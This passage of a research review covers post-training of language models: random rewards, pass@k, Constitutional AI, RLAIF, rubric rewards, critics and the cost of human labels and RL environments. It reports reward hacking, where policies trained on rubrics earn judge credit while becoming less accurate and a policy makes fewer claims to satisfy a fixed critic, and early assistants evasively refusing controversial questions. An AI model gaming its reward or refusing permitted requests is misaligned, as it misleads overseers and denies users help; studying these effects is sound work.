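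Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the clip function in GRPO. Random rewards should raise and lower a token's probability equally on average, but clipping upsets this balance. Once a token has become about 20% more probable, further rewards no longer raise its probability, while penalties can still lower it. A token with a probability of 1% soon reaches that limit, but one at 90% never does, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Training therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write program code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and random rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%.

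Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, think the main cause is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it wrote the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" wrote out the rest of a question about powers of 2 and then solved it. Neither model could complete any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

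Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

A third explanation is that random rewards do little harm to a strong model, because most of its attempts are right and only a few wrong ones can be reinforced by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes updates under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question remains open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models.

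Memorised tests can't be the whole cause, because the arithmetic problems on which Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards were newly generated too. Those gains varied widely between runs, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards are unreliable. Mao and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the stage of pretraining. Early on, even correct rewards helped little. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Random rewards sometimes produced large gains, but only after the model had started training on more focused material. Two versions of OLMo 2 both solved 3.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, but with correct rewards one reached at most 8.5% and the other 55%.

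Many of these gains look larger because the starting model was measured poorly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that papers on reinforcement learning with little data gave for models before training. Compared with official or standardised results, the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, were too low. Shao's group reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did.

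The one-problem result relies heavily on the same model family and the same test. Some of its 38-point gain is probably due to format and memory. The much smaller gain on Llama is a better indication of how much training on one problem helps a model without those advantages.

### Does training add abilities or only reliability?

A model's score normally depends on one attempt at each problem, or the average of several. Pass@k instead counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

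pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training then raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

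A base model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that it solved, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. The base model could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

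*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how a model can lose a solution during training. If the base model rarely solves a problem, a limited number of attempts may all fail, and the policy can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct one. The lost solutions should therefore be mostly to problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others as training continued, which hid the gain in the overall score. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. But when training used only problems from the hardest group, pass@256 rose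 above the base model's on difficult tests, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. The study divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing: the model reaches an answer before it runs out of tokens.
- Reliability: answers that it does finish are right more often.
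- Reach: it solves problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts.

Eight attempts can miss a solution by chance, so Yang subtracts the number of problems that only the starting model solved from the number that only the trained model solved. After this correction, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain came mostly from greater reliability. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up.

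In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models had different first choices. Their first choices differed at only about 4% of tokens.

| Who chose the tokens | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
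| Base model, with the trained model choosing about 4% | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not match the effect of the trained model's later choices, so training had taught it when to change its approach. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Another study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), found that training changed which outputs a model was most likely to produce but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

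A model needs outside help to learn from problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training with a verifier lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then looked for problems near the edge of each model's ability, had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them, and trained the model on those solutions before starting reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, which used about 60 solutions in total, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'.

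The evidence for Yue and colleagues' result is strong for small models and fairly short training runs, but it doesn't establish that the same limit holds for longer runs or larger models. Pass@k is also a lenient test. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a model would solve 64% of the problems that it solves in only 0.1% of attempts, so a high pass@k doesn't show that a model can solve problems reliably.

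Training that makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can also amount to giving it a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time.

### Majority votes and problems that models write

A model can be trained without an answer key if it already gives the right answer more often than any other answer. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem, seven of them give the answer 12, and no other answer appears more than three times. A program can treat 12 as correct and reward those seven attempts. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score almost as much as training with the true answers did. The most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt, as it was for R1-Zero on AIME,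 and this training can teach the model to give that answer on its first attempt.

The vote contains no outside information, though, so if the model's most common answer is wrong, training makes the mistake more frequent, as rewarding "4" did for the sail question.

A model can also write the problems. In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, a model sets itself puzzles about short programs, and running the programs checks the answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CPMöbius*, point out that when one model earns rewards for stumping another, it can end up writing nonsensical or unlearnable problems. Their method instead trains a "Coach" to write problems that help a "Player" improve:

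1. The Coach writes a batch of mathematics problems.
2. The Player makes several attempts at each, and a majority vote decides the answer. The program replaces a problem if fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the attempts agree with the vote.
3. GRPO trains the Player on the remaining problems.
4. The Player takes a fixed test. The Coach's reward for each problem is the Player's average reward on it, multiplied by the change in the Player's test score.

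If the Player's score falls, the Coach receives a negative reward and becomes less likely to write such problems again. The method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by 4.9 points.

Li and colleagues call the training "data-free", but the term applies only to the stage in which the two models train together. They first prepared the Coach on 4,000 existing problems, and the fixed test uses questions with known answers from the American Mathematics Competitions. Those answers influence the Coach's training throughout, although the Coach is never shown them. The Player had also received instruction training before the experiment. The loop therefore needs no new human work for each problem, but it depends on earlier human work to judge whether the problems help.

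### Little new data, a lot of old data

In these experiments, small models mostly learned to use what they already had from pretraining. Training on a single problem can bring out algebra skills that the problem doesn't involve, and 13 changed numbers are too few to store much new mathematics. The experiments with wrong and random rewards also support this explanation, although only correct rewards worked reliably on problems that the model couldn't have memorised.

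Training on one problem therefore needs little new human data, though the total amount of human data involved is still large. The result also doesn't show that DeepSeek could have replaced its 88,000 problems with one. Wang and colleagues compared training on one problem with training on at most 7,500, using a model limited to 3,072 tokens per attempt. The model that had already learned from R1 did better with more problems.

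### The five counts for one-problem training

These figures are for the sail question up to step 1,860, including the run that Wang and colleagues used to choose it.

- Human judgements: none.
- Human-written problems or answers: one in the final run, chosen from 1,209 with known answers.
- Attempts generated: about 1.9 million at the sail question and 0.5 million in the run before it, together nearly half as many as R1-Zero made.
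- Computation: no published figure. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, both runs would take roughly 3 × 10^19 operations, about a three-hundredth of R1-Zero's total.
- Money: no published figure. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would probably cost a few hundred dollars.

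## Writing, advice and other tasks that no program can check

InstructGPT's customers mostly asked for open-ended writing or ideas, and no program can check whether the answers are good. Researchers have tried using AI judges, lists of criteria, reference answers and automated critics in place of the people who compared such answers. These can reduce the number of human comparisons, sometimes to zero, but each relies on another kind of human work or on a model already trained on human work.

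### Written principles instead of harmlessness labels

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to answer controversial questions because the crowdworkers who compared their answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to change this without collecting new labels. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles, called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

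The training starts from a model that RLHF has already made helpful but not harmless. In the first stage, the researchers give this model requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it first to point out what is harmful about its answer, then to rewrite it. In the new version, the model calls the break-in an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers repeat this with principles drawn at random, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.

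In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as usual. Constitutional AI therefore removes the human labels for harmlessness but keeps the reward model and the human labels for helpfulness.

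Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people who produced the human labels had rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions. This still favours written principles, because when a developer's aims change, they can rewrite a sentence and run the training again, whereas old labels become misleading.

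Ten principles of 40 tokens each would contain about 1,200 bits at Ord's 3 bits per token, compared with at least 55,000 useful bits in InstructGPT's rankings. They can be enough only because the judge learned what words like "toxic" and "illegal" mean in its earlier training.

The obvious objection is that a few employees now choose the values. Bai and colleagues admit they picked the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and think more people should have a say in future. They also point out that tens of thousands of labels contain values too, which nobody can identify by reading through the labels.

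### Human and AI labels on the same tasks

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The AI labels came from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasons for preferring one of two answers, and the probabilities it then gave to "1" and "2" served as the label.

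The order of the two answers influenced the judge's choice, most strongly when the judge was a small model. To offset this bias, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a summary has a 70% chance of winning when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its label is 60%.

They trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the original human labels, then trained a policy against each. People judged the results.

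| Comparison | Wins on summaries | Wins on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against supervised fine-tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against supervised fine-tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

On requests that invite harmful answers, people rated 88% of a model's answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% after supervised fine-tuning only. This is better evidence than most later studies offer, because people did the final judging. The model that produced the AI labels had no reinforcement learning on human preferences, so it must have learned what people like from ordinary text and example answers.

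The tasks were fairly easy to judge, though. Most people agree on what makes a good summary, and language models are trained on a lot of text about it. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats AI feedback as a substitute for the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, so any bias in the AI judge can carry over into training. One remedy it describes is to combine many cheap AI labels with a small number of good human ones. Researchers have proved guarantees for recovering human preferences this way. Lee and colleagues tried a simple mixture of both, but it did no better than human labels alone.

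### Using the judge's score as the reward

An AI judge can also do without a reward model by scoring each attempt during training. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and a program averages the ratings by their probabilities:

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives a 20% chance to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. A reward model can become less accurate as the policy's answers change from those it was trained on. The judge doesn't have this problem, because it never trained on an earlier policy's answers. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on these scores 74% of the time over the supervised model's, and 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size. The judge was no larger than the policy, and for dialogue it was the model the policy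 started from.

*RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) used judges that reason at length before giving a score. For open-ended tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 1,000 real user prompts, with a copy of the same model as the judge. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge compared every pair in both orders, for 56 comparisons per prompt. The table compares the results with those from training against two published 8-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4.1 judged those on ArenaHard.

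| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, difficult prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Athene reward model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Skywork reward model | 47.2% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| The model as its own judge | 49.2% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

A small model judging its own answers matched or beat two much larger reward models overall, but on creative writing it was not clearly better than the stronger of the two. No people rated the answers, so the gains may partly reflect preferences that AI judges share, as with R1's gains.

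Self-judging also has limits. On mathematics problems that are hard to check by rule, Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges on 18,774 examples that a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had marked right or wrong. Training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge from 70% to 81%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge stayed at 57%. The small policy's average on five mathematics contests rose from 35.2% to 38.8% when an untrained copy of itself was the judge, and to 43.4% with the trained 32-billion-parameter judge.

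This makes the method seem dependent on a stronger model. The best evidence against this is that the trained judge produced a better policy than its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, did when it supplied the rewards directly (41.3%). But that result was in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a judge for the open-ended tasks.

### A medical question and its rubric

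A single score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric spells it out as a list of criteria for one particular question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the data company Scale AI turned such lists into rewards. The simplest version is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the judge finds that answer y meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With only one criterion, "the answer matches the key", this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

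One question in their medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. Suppose one answer gives the safe dose and explains it but shows no calculation, and another calculates 780 and recommends the full amount.

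| Criterion | Weight | Safe dose, no calculation | Full dose, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the right formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
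| Says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The safe answer scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49, and the dangerous answer scores 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. The fourth criterion has two parts, and a careless judge might give credit for the steps to 780 and overlook the missing reduction. The dangerous answer would then score 0.51, more than the safe one. If the attempts at this question average about 0.45, that mistake turns the dangerous answer's advantage from negative to positive, and training makes that answer more probable.

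A doctor who writes a rubric has to say in advance what a good answer contains, rather than just recognise the better of two answers. The judge can then apply the rubric to any number of attempts, whereas a comparison covers only the two answers compared. With 16 attempts per question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the judge can use a rubric of seven criteria to give 112 verdicts without any further human work.

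GPT-4o, not a doctor, wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers, which came from experts or stronger models. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. To find out how much is lost by using GPT-4o's rubrics instead, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the training used | HealthBench score |
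|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Models could write the rubrics in place of physicians, but only if they had reference answers to work from. Rubrics written without reference answers did only slightly better than showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up the weights of individual items.

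### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The main objection to rubrics comes from the same company. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of these credits a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

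| Judge used in training | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

About 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. Another 35% were for content that the judge inferred but the answer didn't contain. The rest were for loose matches, such as an answer that was on topic but never made the required claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that judges kept giving credit after researchers removed the required information from an answer.

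A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete by 1.07 points, but less concise by 2.91, less relevant by 1.10 and less accurate by 0.85.

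Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are to blame. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the criteria about pitfalls did not change their results, and suspected that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

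No doctors compared the answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' final test, so the panel's preference for short answers may explain some of the reversal. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. The findings also weaken the earlier HealthBench results, because GPT-4o-mini had judged the answers in both training and the main tests. Gunjal and colleagues' gains on multiple-choice science questions are smaller but more convincing, because they don't depend on a judge's opinion.

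Mahmoud and colleagues found one of several remedies, a way to tell when to stop training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

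*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. None of these methods guarantees that a rubric covers everything that matters, so someone still has to read the answers to find what has gone wrong.

### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

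A reference answer can also supply the reward without any judge. In VeriFree, the method of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning, and a program puts the reference answer in place of the policy's own. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer:

R(z) = πθ(y* | x, z)

where x is the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer. Suppose that after a certain line of reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 70% of the time. A verifier that accepts only that answer would give a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time, which has the same average but less noise.

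The training set contained about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to chemistry. Training with a language model as the verifier reached 65.9%. The two methods performed equally well with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

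VeriFree uses only one wording of each answer as its reference. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads to "1.6" receives little reward. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their mathematics data, results improved only slightly, so relying on one wording does little harm when answers are short.

Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward is a much bigger problem for writing, where answers are long, than for tasks with short answers. If a policy gives each token of a 300-token reference answer a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−29. Better reasoning that raises this to 81% per token makes the answer about 40 times more probable, but the reward is still practically zero. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) found that VeriFree, which uses this reward, made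 no progress on long answers for this reason.

They recommend the logarithm of the probability, which in the example rises from −66.9 to −63.2. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes logarithms as more practical for long references. But on long answers, training with this reward did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, so for a letter of condolence the method amounts to imitating an existing letter.

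### A critic that looks for one mistake

A long answer may have to meet so many criteria that nobody can list or check them all. An answer is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test, so *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, the critic, to find that test. When the policy writes a short biography, the critic picks a claim that is probably false, and an outside program, the validator, checks it against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the policy earns it if the claim is true. Both models then learn from the results through DPO.

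In each round, the policy wrote 10 biographies of each of 120 people, and the critic picked four claims from each biography, for a total of 4,800 checks. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies.

| Method | Share of claims that are correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 439,000 |
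| Checking the critic's choices | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The critic has to keep learning. When it was fixed, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a similar accuracy mainly by making fewer claims, with 17.8 correct claims per biography compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning. The method also depends entirely on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

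RLAC therefore reduces the work of checking but doesn't make it possible to check anything new. It can correct a wrong date in an obituary by checking Wikipedia, but it can't check the tone that way. A person could judge the critic's complaints instead, but there would be 77,000 of them, more than twice the number of rankings InstructGPT used (33,207).

Developers can also train a model on the criticism itself. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a policy that learns from answers and the comments on them, without converting the comments into scores. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to follow comments may also follow mistaken ones.

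### What developers still use human preferences for

AI feedback began as a replacement for preference labels. According to the RLHF Book, developers now also use it to evaluate models and to grade answers against rubrics. DeepSeek followed this pattern, moving from machine-judged comparisons for R1 to rubrics for V4, although V4 still needed a small set of human annotations.

Meta's chat system continues to need preference data because its reward models did badly on each new batch of comparisons. Meta would not have learned from a fixed list of principles that the reward models were out of date.

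These accounts don't show how much preference data the leading commercial models use, but they suggest that it is hardest to replace for conversation. People may recognise a good conversation only when they see one, whereas they can often say in advance what a medical answer should contain.

Human judgement is also needed to check automated judges. Mahmoud and colleagues could trust their panel on single criteria because it agreed with human experts about as much as experts agree with one another. That comparison covered only whether an answer meets a stated criterion, not whether people would prefer the answer as a whole.

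### The five counts for a rubric run

These figures are for one pass over Gunjal and colleagues' main medical dataset.

- Human judgements: none during training.
- Human-written problems or answers: about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, some of them written by models. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 155,000 criteria.
- Attempts generated: about 320,000, or 16 for each question.
- Computation: roughly 2 × 10^19 operations at 1,000 tokens per attempt, not counting the judge.
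- Money: the rent of one machine with eight H100 graphics processors, plus OpenAI's charges for writing the rubrics and judging the attempts.

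## What preference labels and checkable tasks cost

Developers who don't want to rely on AI judges have to pay people, either to compare answers or to write tasks that a program can check. A comparison costs a few dollars, and a task usually costs hundreds. Buyers and sellers rarely publish their contracts, so most of the known prices are estimates or come from interviews.

### Human preferences at $5 to $20 each

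At the start of 2025, Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* that a human preference label costs about $5 to $20 and an AI label less than one cent. His estimate for human labels is far above the $0.67 per label that Raghavendra and colleagues cite, probably because it reflects harder comparisons, more skilled people and the vendor's margin.

Meta used about 1.4 million preference pairs for Llama 2, which would have cost $7 million to $28 million at Lambert's prices. But a guess in Interconnects puts Meta's spending on all of Llama 2's post-training, including staff and computing, at only $10 million to $20 million. If both estimates are roughly right, Meta paid close to the bottom of the price range for the preference pairs. The guess for Llama 3.1's post-training is more than $50 million, even though the amount of preference data was similar, because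 the models were larger and about 200 people worked on post-training. None of these dollar figures comes from Meta.

The same prices give a rough estimate of what InstructGPT's 33,207 training rankings would cost. The estimate depends on how a vendor would charge for ranking four to nine answers at once.

| What the vendor charges for | Number | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
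| Each ranking | 33,207 | $166,000 | $664,000 |
| Each comparison between neighbours in a ranking | 100,000 to 266,000 | $0.5 to $1.3 million | $2.0 to $5.3 million |
| Every pair | 200,000 to 1.2 million | $1.0 to $6.0 million | $4.0 to $23.9 million |

The middle row is the most reasonable, because ranking several responses takes more work than comparing two, but most of the pairwise preferences follow from the others. This calculation is only an illustration, since OpenAI hired its own contractors years before Lambert's estimate. At under a cent each, AI labels for every pair would cost less than $12,000.

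### Six weeks of deliveries

Developers usually buy preference data in bulk. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. That buys 25,000 to 100,000 labels at $5 to $20 each.

The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the buyer often discards many of the labels that arrive in that time. If a third of the labels go unused, the real price rises to between $7.50 and $30 per useful label. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but a team without a working training pipeline may have to keep collecting labels on a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used to train a final model.

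A developer also can't always postpone the work to wait for a better model, because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Google DeepMind's method needed about a tenth of the labels. At Lambert's prices, 20,000 labels would cost $100,000 to $400,000, compared with $1 million to $4 million for 200,000. But the method relies on more than 300 small batches, and a contract like this one has only six deliveries.

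### What goes into a checkable task

A mathematics problem needs little more than a question and a correct answer. A task for an agent also needs an environment, meaning the files, programs and tools the model can use. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The copy has made-up listings and working filters, and a program called a grader checks the model's answer.

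For programming tasks, much of this material already exists. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how the SWE-rebench project turned old software changes into tasks:

1. It started with about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 public code collections.
2. A program kept changes that the project's owners had accepted, that described the problem well enough, and that came with tests.
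3. A language model wrote instructions for installing each piece of software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can run safely.
4. A program ran the tests before and after the original fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, and every test that failed then had to pass afterwards, without breaking any others.

Only 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%, remained. Another project, SWE-smith, puts new bugs into working software and keeps those that make an existing test fail. Both methods need little new human work per task because programmers wrote the code and the tests years ago. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed startups just for their private code.

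Office work has no comparable archive of tests, so engineers build a copy of the software used in a job, and people who know that job write the tasks, expected solutions and grading rules. Accountants might write tax tasks, for example, and doctors medical ones. Developers either hire these experts directly or contract them through companies such as Mercor and Surge, usually for at least three months. Software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products.

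Someone then has to check the tasks. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, so buyers often ask for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This test can reject good tasks, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time still has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. When every attempt fails, a second expert can try the task without seeing the solution, to find out whether it is possible. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model.

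### Prices for environments and tasks

| What a developer buys | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One AI preference label | Under $0.01 | Lambert's estimate |
| One human preference label | $5 to $20 | Lambert's estimate |
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviews by Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel's report |
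| A copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interview by Barber and Denain |
| A small preference contract | About $500,000 | Lambert's example |
| An environment contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Interviews by Barber and Denain |

One website copy can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds only $100 to the price of each, so the tasks usually cost more than the website. Exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would total several million dollars at $20,000 each, and that developers reuse them for later models.

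Vendors argue that expensive tasks are worth the money because training on them is expensive too. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing for one task in one training run as

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

With five runs, the total is $2,400. From this, they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, so it benefits if buyers accept that price.

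Several of the estimate's inputs are high. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, not what it cost to produce. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, and at the 100,000 tokens the company was then seeing, one run would cost $96. The estimate also uses R1's figure of 64 attempts, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero made only 16 per problem in each round. The point holds for long tasks, where a bad grader can waste more money on computing than a good one would have cost. It is much weaker for short mathematics problems, since R1-Zero's whole run cost about $2.30 in computing per problem.

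### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The best-known figure for total spending comes from a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain, who cite the report, don't say how much the company actually spent.

Vendors' revenue shows that the market for human work is large, although the figures don't separate environments from other data. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document reported on by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, some of whose work is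 testing models rather than training them.

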